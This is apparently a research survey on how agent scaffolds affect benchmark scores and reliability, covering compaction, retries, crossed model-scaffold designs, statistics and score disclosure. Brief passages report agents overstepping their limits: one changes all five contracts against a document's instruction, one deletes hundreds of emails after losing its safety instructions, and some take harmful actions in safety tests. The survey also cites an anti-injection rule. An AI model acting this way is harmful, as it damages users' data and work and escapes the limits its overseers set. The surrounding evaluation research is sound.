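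This is only one task, and ten successes do not prove near-perfect reliability. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about once in every 18 sets of ten. The comparison also adds specifications and tests at the same time, so it can't show which of them helped Luna. Jain founded Specmatic, which makes tools for testing software against specifications, although the results for Sol do little to promote such tools.

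An extra check can make an agent less reliable if the agent rarely makes errors. Suppose a check catches and repairs half of an agent's errors but causes 2% of runs to fail, for example by rejecting a correct result until time runs out. An agent that is right 80% of the time would improve to about 88%, but one that is right 98% of the time would drop to about 97%. The check lowers reliability for any agent that is already right more than about 96% of the time, so it may need to be removed when a more accurate model is introduced.

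### Instructions, tested separately

Jain's experiment mixed information with feedback. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) separately varied two kinds of instruction. The first was a set of "skills", files that explain the commands for simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and other office services. The second was a page of ten general rules, such as "process every item" and "verify a target before deleting it". They tested six models in four scaffolds on 44 tasks, with five runs per task.

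In the OpenClaw scaffold, the models succeeded in 0% to 8% of runs without either kind of instruction and in 39% to 63% with both. This gain mostly shows that the agents had lacked basic information. Without the skills, they invented commands that did not exist, and many runs ended within three steps. In Codex, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 30% of runs even without the instructions, because Codex includes some tool definitions.

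The separate effects of the skills and the rules are less certain, because only five of the eleven model-scaffold pairings have results for every combination of the two. Either the skills or the rules alone raised the success rates of two capable models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to roughly 55% to 60%, and adding the other hardly helped. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite benefited from both.

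Agents that could do more also did more damage, and adding the rules did not always make Flash-Lite safer. In Google's Gemini CLI scaffold, the model took a harmful action in 48% of safety-test runs with the skills alone and in 33% with both the skills and the rules. In OpenClaw, its rate rose from 18% to 23% when the rules were added.

Li and colleagues report average scores, not repeated success, although they ran each task five times and could have calculated pass^5. Outcome consistency would be a poor measure here, because three of the models failed every run in OpenClaw without instructions, which already gives them a perfect consistency score. In an earlier pilot with 30 runs per task, differences between tasks accounted for about 48% of the variation in scores. Roughly half of the variation therefore came from differences between runs of the same task, even though the agent had the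 skills.

The gains may also be smaller on new tasks. The researchers wrote the ten rules after studying failures on most of the same tasks, and they describe the measured improvement as an upper bound.

### Rules that do not fit the task

One of the ten rules tells the agent to ignore instructions hidden in documents, to protect it against attackers. In one task, a legal review contained an instruction not to amend the contracts until the clients had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code classified this as a hidden instruction under the rule and changed all five contracts.

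A single error in rules written in code can affect many answers at once. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolds that AI agents built independently, under the same conditions, for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. Results varied most where the agents had written fixed rules for solving a benchmark's questions. One logic error could change accuracy by tens of points over more than a thousand questions. Scaffolds containing only instructions gave more consistent results but helped less.

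That variation is between builds, not between runs of one agent. A scaffold with a faulty rule would fail on the same questions every time, so repeated runs would agree and the mistake would go unnoticed. To find it, someone has to check the answers or compare several builds.

### Shortening old tool results

A long task fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text that it can read at once, with old files, searches and error messages. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two settings of one coding scaffold. The first keeps the full conversation and stops the run when the window is full. The second adds several features:

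- Once the text fills half the window, the scaffold shortens old tool results to their beginning and end. The newest four stay complete, and the older a result is, the less of it remains.
- If the model repeats a failing command or keeps rereading files without making an edit, the scaffold tells it to change its approach.
- The scaffold corrects or blocks a few predictable command mistakes.

None of this requires an extra model call. Lewis ran Qwen3.6 once per task in each setting, on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and with three window sizes:

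| Window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with added features | Solved only with full history | Solved only with added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

The features helped a lot when the context window was small but made no difference to the total number of tasks solved when it was large. The same settings also helped three other models in the smallest window. Devstral, for example, went from 22 solved tasks to 53. Part of the gain comes from being able to keep working, because runs with the full history often ended early when the window filled up. With the features, Qwen3.6 took about twice as many turns.

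Lewis changed all the features together, so cannot say which one mattered. Lewis did confirm that the shortening took effect in 140 of the 169 runs with the smallest window. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a test of shortened tool results, but could not confirm that the shortening took effect because the logs did not include the original lengths.

One run per task also can't show whether repeated runs would agree more often. In the largest window, 19 of the 169 tasks (11%) had different results in the two settings. Liu and Han found 13% disagreement when they reran unchanged agents on other tasks, so chance alone could explain those 19 differences.

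### Replacing the history with a summary

Many scaffolds have the model summarise the conversation and then continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested compaction with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks. They lowered the context limit in stages, from 48,000 tokens to as few as 8,000 on some benchmarks. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for Sol.

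The researchers even made the agents write a new summary after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus scored 70.0% with its full history and 70.2% with the summaries, while Sol's score fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. The researchers estimate that compaction on the long tasks would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8. The estimate assumes that prices reflect the lower cost of serving short contexts, but providers usually charge a flat rate per token.

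For strong models, then, summaries seem to lower average accuracy only slightly. Most of the changes are no larger than the differences between reruns of an unchanged agent. But the averages don't show whether the agents still succeed as consistently when they repeat the same task.

Compaction lowered repeated success where researchers did measure it. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, ran MiniMax-M3 twice on each of 147 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. As they reduced the space for the conversation, average success fell and the share of tasks solved in only one of the two runs (the gap between pass@2 and pass^2) grew. The agent went from solving some tasks in both runs to solving them in only one.

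*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, with three runs on each of 90 AppWorld tasks. Pass^3 fell much faster than pass@3 as the context window shrank. These results show why an almost unchanged average is not enough to show that an agent is repeatable, but they do not contradict those of Belcak and colleagues, who used different models and tasks.

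Missing facts can't fully explain this, because an agent in AppWorld can look them up again. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent also loses track of what it has already done. They restored the same point in a task and let the agent continue from either a summary or the recent history. With the summary, blocked or failed actions were about 11 percentage points more common on the next step, and the agent later repeated more of its earlier calls, which for a refund agent could mean issuing the same refund twice.

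Losing an instruction can be just as serious. Li and colleagues cite a study in which an agent lost its safety instructions during compaction and deleted hundreds of emails.

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that when a model summarised the same text ten times, the summaries differed in length and content, and the differences grew with longer texts. Lewis's shortening rule avoids this variation because it always cuts the same history in the same way. In Min and colleagues' tests, deleting the oldest text matched or slightly beat summaries at all but the smallest limit, where the agent succeeded in 72.8% of runs with summaries and 42.2% with deletion.

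Better summaries can recover some of the lost reliability. Min and colleagues compared summaries by counting the agent's blocked and repeated actions over the next few steps, then used the results to improve the instructions for writing summaries. They developed the instructions with MiniMax-M3 and tested them on Kimi-K2.7-Code, which had a higher average success rate and pass^2 with the improved summaries than with its full history. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

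## How can an evaluation separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's?

Better summaries made Kimi-K2.7-Code succeed more consistently, but a score published under the model's name would credit that gain to the model. An evaluator who wants to separate the two has three designs to choose from:

- With a common scaffold, every model runs in the same software.
- With best scaffolds, each model runs in the software that suits it best, often its developer's own product.
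- In a crossed design, every model runs in every scaffold.

These designs can rank the same models differently even when every score is exact.

### Two models in two scaffolds

Suppose an evaluator crosses two models with two scaffolds and gets these success rates (%):

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 65 | 62 | 63.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 66 | 64.25 |

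On average, model A scores 1.5 points higher than model B, and scores are 3.5 points higher with scaffold 2 than with scaffold 1. But switching from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 raises A's score by 10 points and lowers B's by 3. The difference between those two changes, 10 − (−3) = 13 points, is the interaction. If the interaction were zero, the switch would change both models' scores by the same amount, and their order would be the same in both scaffolds.

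With scaffold 1, model B scores 5 points higher than model A. With scaffold 2, A scores 8 points higher than B. If each model runs in its best scaffold, A scores 70 and B scores 65. All three comparisons are valid, but which one matters depends on whether the buyer can choose the scaffold. An airline that is committed to scaffold 1 should buy model B, and one that can choose both the model and the scaffold should buy model A with scaffold 2.

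The average isn't neutral either, because it assumes that half the work runs in each scaffold. If a share w of the work runs in scaffold 2, A leads by 13w − 5 points, so A is the better choice only when w is above about 38%.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a single score, because it is calculated from four scores and combines their noise. If each score came from one run on each of 100 different tasks, the standard error of the interaction would be nearly 10 points, and a 13-point interaction could easily be due to chance.

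Such reversals occur on public leaderboards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, identified the model and scaffold behind many of the submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Six of the nine interactions they tested between model and scaffold remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. In one case, the scaffold that scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower with GPT-4o, with an interaction of 15 points.

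Such data can't prove that the scaffold caused the reversal, because each team chose and tuned its own submission. A scaffold's name is also a poor guide to what ran, since three submissions that named the same scaffold and model solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

### One scaffold for everyone, or the best for each

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept only the common scaffold and the crossed design for comparing models. They argue that a model receives text selected by the scaffold rather than the task directly, and that the scaffold also determines what happens to the model's output. A test score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. When two papers report different models in different scaffolds, a reader can't tell whether the model or the scaffold produced the gap in scores. Using a common scaffold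 removes the scaffold difference, while a crossed design measures the effects of both.

A common scaffold can still favour some models, as scaffold 1 favours model B above. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this, and cite a scaffold that its developers had tuned for one model and that gave a lower score with another. They argue that a common scaffold ranks models correctly only for that scaffold, so evaluators have to report which scaffold they used.

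The interface used to connect to a model can also bias a comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the developer MiniMax reported a τ-bench score 23 percentage points higher through its own interface than through the standard one. MiniMax's model would therefore be at a large disadvantage even if an evaluator used the standard interface for every model.

Using the best available scaffolds avoids this problem and shows what a customer could get today. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of current systems. For comparing models, it recommends a standard scaffold, because customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test.

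Some of the gain from tuning a scaffold is luck. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions on the same 100 tasks and publishes the best score. If rerunning a scaffold changes the result on 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found on hard coding tasks, that score will on average be about 4 points too high, which gives the developer an advantage over a rival that tried only one version. An evaluator can remove this advantage by choosing each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. Developers who put more work into their scaffolds will still score higher, because their scaffolds are better.

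A developer's own product isn't always the best scaffold for its model. *Harness or Model?* compared developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 tasks and found no detectable average advantage for either. For Claude Opus 4.8, however, the effect of the scaffold changed direction between two kinds of work, with an interaction of 33 points (95% interval 10 to 57). The best scaffold for a model may therefore depend on the task.

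An airline that wants to replace the model in its existing scaffold needs to know how much of a rival agent's score would come with the model. Some people object that separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's is artificial, because customers always use the two together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that this is true of deployment, and an airline buying a finished agent can test finished agents.

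### Crossing every model with every scaffold

To test their argument, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries after tool failures and kept the whole conversation. The improved one added up to three attempts at failed calls, clearer error messages, fewer tools and a compressed history. The full one added self-checks, loop detection and the ability to return to an earlier state. These are the average success rates (%):

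| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) across scaffolds for a given model was 7.8 times the variance across models for a given scaffold.

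That ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers put in the grid. They chose models with nearly equal scores on another coding leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. A grid with one weak model and three similar scaffolds would give the opposite result, as ShellBench's grid did with its wide range of models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and don't present 7.8 as universal.

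The ratio also includes the interaction between model and scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study that crosses models and scaffolds on medical tasks, notes that this interaction enters both averages and so reports it separately. Doing the same here attributes about 88% of the variation in the nine scores to the scaffold, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction. Most of what the ratio counts as variance between models is therefore interaction.

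Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one successful run out of 200. The other three, with gaps of at least 2 points, are somewhat better evidence but still depend on only a few runs.

The total scores from the two runs of each pairing never differed by more than one task, which is surprisingly stable. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that identical reruns disagreed on about 6% of tasks. At that rate, all nine pairings would come this close in only about one in a thousand such experiments. The published scores don't show why these agents were so much more stable.

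### What more tasks cannot fix

Crossing is expensive, since four scaffolds need four times as many runs as one if the tasks stay the same. But an evaluator can use fewer tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out when this is worthwhile, using a method that psychologists developed for exams with several markers. Their measure is how reliably a test ranks models, from 0 to 1:

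reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s + V_MT/t + V_R/(s × t))

V_M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds and tasks. V_MS is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, V_MT is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, and V_R is the remaining variance. When the evaluator averages each model's scores over s scaffolds and t tasks, adding tasks reduces how much V_MT and V_R contribute to the variance of those averages, but leaves the scaffold term, V_MS/s, unchanged.

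Suppose V_M, V_MS and V_MT are all 1 and V_R is 10. With 400 runs per model, 400 tasks in one scaffold give a reliability of 0.49, while 100 tasks in each of four scaffolds give 0.78. With only one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks are added.

Hardy and colleagues applied their method to HAL's nine benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. They estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

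These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the models at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The interval is so wide that the scaffolds could rank models almost independently or agree fairly well.

Testing every model with every scaffold costs less if each run uses only a sample of tasks. The full set of HAL runs cost over $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and still rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. The reliability figure applies to rankings across many kinds of task, not to a precise score on one benchmark. Each extra scaffold also takes an engineer's time to connect, and a faulty connection can create an interaction that has nothing to do with the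 model.

### Assigning blame for failures

The largest crossed study of why agents fail is Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*. They ran four models in four scaffolds (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) on four benchmarks, and three of the models on two more:

- SWE-bench-45 contains the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that people estimated would take at least an hour.
- Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 command-line tasks.
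- VitaBench has 400 customer-service tasks.
- LOCA-Bench has 75 tasks that require planning with a very long history.
- ClawMark has 100 office tasks that last several simulated days.
- AgentSkillOS has 30 tasks in which the agent selects suitable skills and produces a file.

For each task, every pairing of model and scaffold started from the same state, such as the same version of the code, and had four attempts with matched permissions and limits. The researchers call this "matched replay". They attribute failures by comparing whole runs, not by returning to the moment of a failure and trying again with another model or scaffold. Their evidence therefore shows which pairings fail more often, but not what caused a particular failure. They analysed 52,168 runs, including some from a few extra conditions.

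The SWE-bench-45 results follow the same pattern as the invented table, but with a much larger gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax won by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. The interaction is 36 points. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax solved 87.0% of tasks in Codex CLI and only 12.7% in Pi CLI, so Codex CLI isn't simply a bad scaffold for MiniMax.

Besides success rates, the researchers measured how often a run ended normally with a result the evaluation harness could grade, whether or not it was correct. A low rate of valid completion suggests problems with timeouts, recovery or the connection between model and scaffold. A run that ends normally with the wrong answer points more towards problems with planning, or actions the agent planned but did not carry out.

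A high completion rate can be misleading. On ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 completed every run validly in Codex CLI but scored only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, it completed 88% of runs validly and scored 70.4. In some runs, the model's reasoning described an action it was about to take, but the reply contained neither an action nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored about 12, in 6.75% of runs in Codex CLI, and never in the other two scaffolds.

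The empty replies can't explain most of the 58-point gap, because within each of the two affected scaffolds, runs with empty replies scored less than 1.3 points below runs without them. The cause of the gap remains unclear.

Averaging across benchmarks can hide these mismatches. On SWE-bench-45, Kimi's valid completion rate in Codex CLI was 17.6 points lower than the model's and scaffold's averages would predict, while on LOCA-Bench it was 14.4 points higher. Over all six benchmarks, the difference from the predicted rate was 0.1 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar pattern in safety tests: the scaffold's average effect was negligible, but its interaction with the benchmark was about three times as large.

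One result supports using a common scaffold. OpenCode had the best overall score across the three models that ran on all six benchmarks, and leaving out any one model or benchmark didn't change that. It was the best scaffold for two of the models and close to the best for the third. An evaluator who can test with only one of these four scaffolds could reasonably choose OpenCode, but the study can't show whether it would suit a new model equally well.

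*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that an evaluator looking for the cause of a single failure should restore the exact state of the run, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. Most methods instead have a language model read the record and guess which step caused the failure.

One continuation isn't enough, because the agent might have recovered by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores each changed action against a placebo, a replay from the same step with the original action. Suppose the refund agent has wrongly told a customer that she has no booking. The evaluator restores the run to the moment of the timeout and continues it 20 times with a retry and 20 times without. If the agent succeeds 16 times with the retry and 6 times without, the retry raises its chance of success from that state by about 50 percentage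 points.

The method works only if the restored state closely matches the original run's. A different random number, clock time or hidden setting could change the result. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which restored states are close enough for such an analysis.

### Repeated runs are not independent

Five runs of one task tell an evaluator less about an agent's general ability than single runs of five tasks. If the task is easy, all five runs will probably succeed. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same task, T the number of tasks and K the number of runs of each. For estimating average success on tasks of this kind, the runs carry about as much information as

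T × K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 100 tasks, five runs each and a correlation of 0.6, that is 500 / 3.4, or about 147. For a success rate of 65%, the standard error is 3.9 points rather than the 2.1 one would get by treating all 500 runs as independent. Even with unlimited runs of the same 100 tasks, the equivalent number never exceeds 167, so new tasks help more than further repeats. Repeats are still necessary for pass^k, which a single run can't measure.

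The same correlation helps when an evaluator compares two scaffolds on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty cancel out. In this example, using the same tasks for both scaffolds instead of different ones would reduce the standard error of the difference from 5.6 points to 1.9, provided that changing the scaffold affects every task equally. The benefit is smaller in practice, since Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds often change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average much.

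The safest method is to calculate the difference between setups on each task, then repeatedly draw random samples of tasks, keeping all runs of a task together. The spread of the average difference across these samples gives the margin of error. Starace used this method to compare scaffolds on GAIA.

Leaderboard rankings look much less precise when analysts account for the fact that agents attempt the same tasks. Liu and colleagues compared adjacent submissions in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, using a test that counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. On another SWE-bench set, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs did.

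An informal reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0's public results similarly found that 24 of the 25 pairs of agents next to each other in the ranking differed by no more than noise, as did 23% of all 325 pairs. Treating every run as independent would have made the margins of error about half as wide as they should be. Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied by 15 points across four scaffolds, while the agents ranked fifth to thirteenth were only 5 points apart. But each scaffold in the data ran only one of the models, so the results can't show how much changing the model within a scaffold would affect scores.

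A statistically significant difference between two agents can be small, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that they perform equally well. To claim that they do, an evaluator has to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

### Correcting outcome consistency

Having few runs also inflates outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues calculate it, because random variation in the observed success rate adds to the square. For a task with a true success rate of p and K runs, the score is too high on average by

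4p(1 − p) / K

At p = 0.5 and K = 5, this gives the excess of 0.2 mentioned earlier. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a true outcome consistency of 0.36, but it will score about 0.57 with three runs per task and about 0.42 with ten.

An evaluator who compares two scaffolds can simply use the same number of runs for both. But even then, the bias shrinks the measured difference, because the less consistent scaffold gets the larger bonus. A correction removes the bias:

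corrected consistency = 1 − K/(K − 1) × (1 − measured consistency)

This equals 1 minus twice the share of run pairs that disagree. If the τ-bench scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 (0.795 and 0.829) come from three runs per task, the corrected scores are about 0.69 and 0.74, and the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.05. A single task can get a negative corrected score, so the correction is useful only for averages over many tasks.

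### Testing one feature

Both crossed studies compare whole scaffolds, so they can't isolate one feature. Zhang, Xu and colleagues name switching single layers on and off as the next step. A minimal experiment on retries after failed calls could work like this:

1. Choose 100 tasks and one model, and fix everything else, including instructions, tools, machine limits and any injected faults. Decide on the main measure before starting.
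2. Run every task five times with retries and five times without. Alternate between the two versions, so that a slow hour at the model provider affects both.
3. Give both versions the same limits on time, tokens and money. Otherwise the version with retries may win only because it could work for longer.
4. Count how often a retry actually happened and how often it fixed the problem. If hardly any calls failed, the experiment says almost nothing about retries.
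5. Report pass@1, pass^5, corrected outcome consistency and cost, and calculate margins of error from the differences within each task.

Even under equal limits, the version without retries may stop early and use less compute. A third version could use the same extra compute for something else, such as more steps for the agent. If it does as well as the version with retries, the benefit came from the extra compute and not from retries in particular.

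Suppose the experiment gives these results, where each entry is the number of tasks with that many successes in five runs:

| Successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retries | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| With retries | 20 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 50 |

Pass@1 rises from 62% to 69%, pass^5 from 35% to 50%, and corrected outcome consistency from 0.56 to 0.71. Pass@5 stays at 80%, and the same 20 tasks could fail every time in both versions. The retries have made the agent more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, but haven't let it solve any new ones. An evaluator who reported only pass@1 couldn't tell whether the gain came from greater consistency or from newly solved tasks.

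If these were the only 100 tasks that mattered, random variation between runs would give the 7-point gain in pass@1 a standard error of about 2 points. With one run per task, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the gain could be due to chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a suitable test for the full table, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task in the two versions. It can detect an improvement from two successes to four on a task, which pass^5 would miss.

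The experiment takes 1,000 runs, which would cost about $290 to $530 at the average cost of a ShellBench run in Pi or OpenClaw. Repeating it with a second model would double the cost and produce another two-by-two table, in which the scaffolds differ only in retries. The interaction in that table would show whether both models benefit equally from retries.

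## What should an evaluation report about the scaffold?

Readers of a published score often have to guess which scaffold produced it. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same test, 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not the share of games it solved.

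ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both scaffolds. The Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had already tested these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

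Astra's scores on the games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private show a much larger effect:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The better score also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so readers can't tell from the table how repeatable either score is, or whether Astra really plays worse with low effort than with none. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, which seems inconsistent with the listed costs.

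The Standard score is for comparing models in the same minimal software. ARC Prize had good reason to start there, because a score from a scaffold built for particular games is weak evidence about the model. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses general features that any developer can switch on. Its score is the better guide to what a customer could get from Astra, but it can't be compared with another model's Standard score.

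At Astra's launch, OpenAI compared scores from different scaffolds. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses that it ran Astra in its own scaffold, "which changes two settings". The table omits Astra's score in the same scaffold as Sol, 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

Buntz (2026) reported both scores, leading with the lower one, in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The technology news site TNW initially compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize now labels each result with its scaffold and plans to publish both scores.

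### What leaderboards and developers disclose

Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks, lists a scaffold beside every model. Its top entries are "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)" at 34.4% and "Fable 5 (Claude Code)" at 33.8%. Artificial Analysis adds "with fallback" to the label when a second model may have answered. Both labels show that the score reflects more than one piece of software, but Terminal-Bench's chart gives no scaffold versions or retry limits.

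The number of runs is also unclear. Terminal-Bench's chart of individual runs shows 370 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which is five per task, but only 272 for Sol and 265 for Fable 5. The organisers may have planned fewer runs for those two, but if they planned 370 for Sol and all 98 missing runs failed, its true score would be about 25%.

Developers usually describe their methods in a system card, a technical document that accompanies a new model, but these cards vary in detail. OpenAI's launch post refers readers to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 for details of three changes that Anthropic made to one benchmark. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that Astra's card does not always describe how OpenAI ran its evaluations. TNW reports that they told Fortune the card omits the number of test items for a hallucination test.

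OpenAI's launch post contains one good example of reporting results with a scaffold feature on and off. Auto-review, part of OpenAI's coding scaffold, can deny an agent's actions. On an internal safety test of computer use, where lower is better, Sol scored 22.0% without Auto-review and 4.3% with it, while Astra scored 2.4% and 1.8%. If the post had given only the scores with Auto-review, readers would have missed most of the difference between the models. A customer who uses Auto-review would have overestimated the benefit of switching to Astra if the post had given only the scores without it.

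Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort" without listing the other attempts. It also revised five figures after publication, according to Fortune's comparison of archived copies. One revision doubled Sol's score on a software exploit test by using a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that such scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed.

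### Official guidance

Government bodies published several documents on evaluation in 2026. The advice to evaluators is voluntary, and the most detailed list leaves out agents.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. It also advises them to keep full logs, run several trials per item, and note which settings they tried and discarded. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, developed this guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But it doesn't cover evaluations of agents, and it refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design. It includes no specific advice to report retry limits, fallback models or human approvals.

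NIST AI 800-2 is a draft on automated benchmark evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers both language models and agents, and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers praise the draft's advice to document settings and consider publishing results for each test item. Their main complaint is that it treats repeated runs as an optional way to reduce uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and ask evaluators to report how much results vary between runs.

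NIST has advised benchmark designers to standardise what agents may and may not use, partly to make cheating easier to catch. The Network notes that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to be demonstrably reproducible. An evaluator could hardly show that an agent's evaluation is reproducible without recording the scaffold.

### The Harness Card

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who argue for common scaffolds or crossed designs, also propose that every benchmark submission include a "Harness Card" with seven parts:

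| Part | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Operating environment, isolation, file and network access, limits on time and steps, how the evaluation starts |
| Tools | Tool list and descriptions, how the scaffold selects tools, error format, which errors it can retry, whether the model sees each tool |
| Context | Size limit, order of material, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory, caching |
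| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, escalation, delegation, returns to an earlier state |
| Observability | Logs, format of run records, saved states, whether others can audit failures |
| Verification | Reading and checking of outputs, self-checks, tests, detection of anomalies, final validation |
| Governance | Permissions, allowed and forbidden actions, limits on side effects, handling of secrets, human approval points |

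The card would have made the cause of Astra's two scores easy to find, under "Context". But it has no field for runs per task, excluded runs, cost or the intervention rate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report the runs and costs of their own experiment elsewhere in the paper.

A short description of a scaffold can leave out retries. One paper describes its minimal scaffold as having "no retry logic", but the full specification allows one retry when the model's output is malformed. The paper's sample card for its most elaborate scaffold mentions three attempts at failed calls but omits the retries for malformed output.

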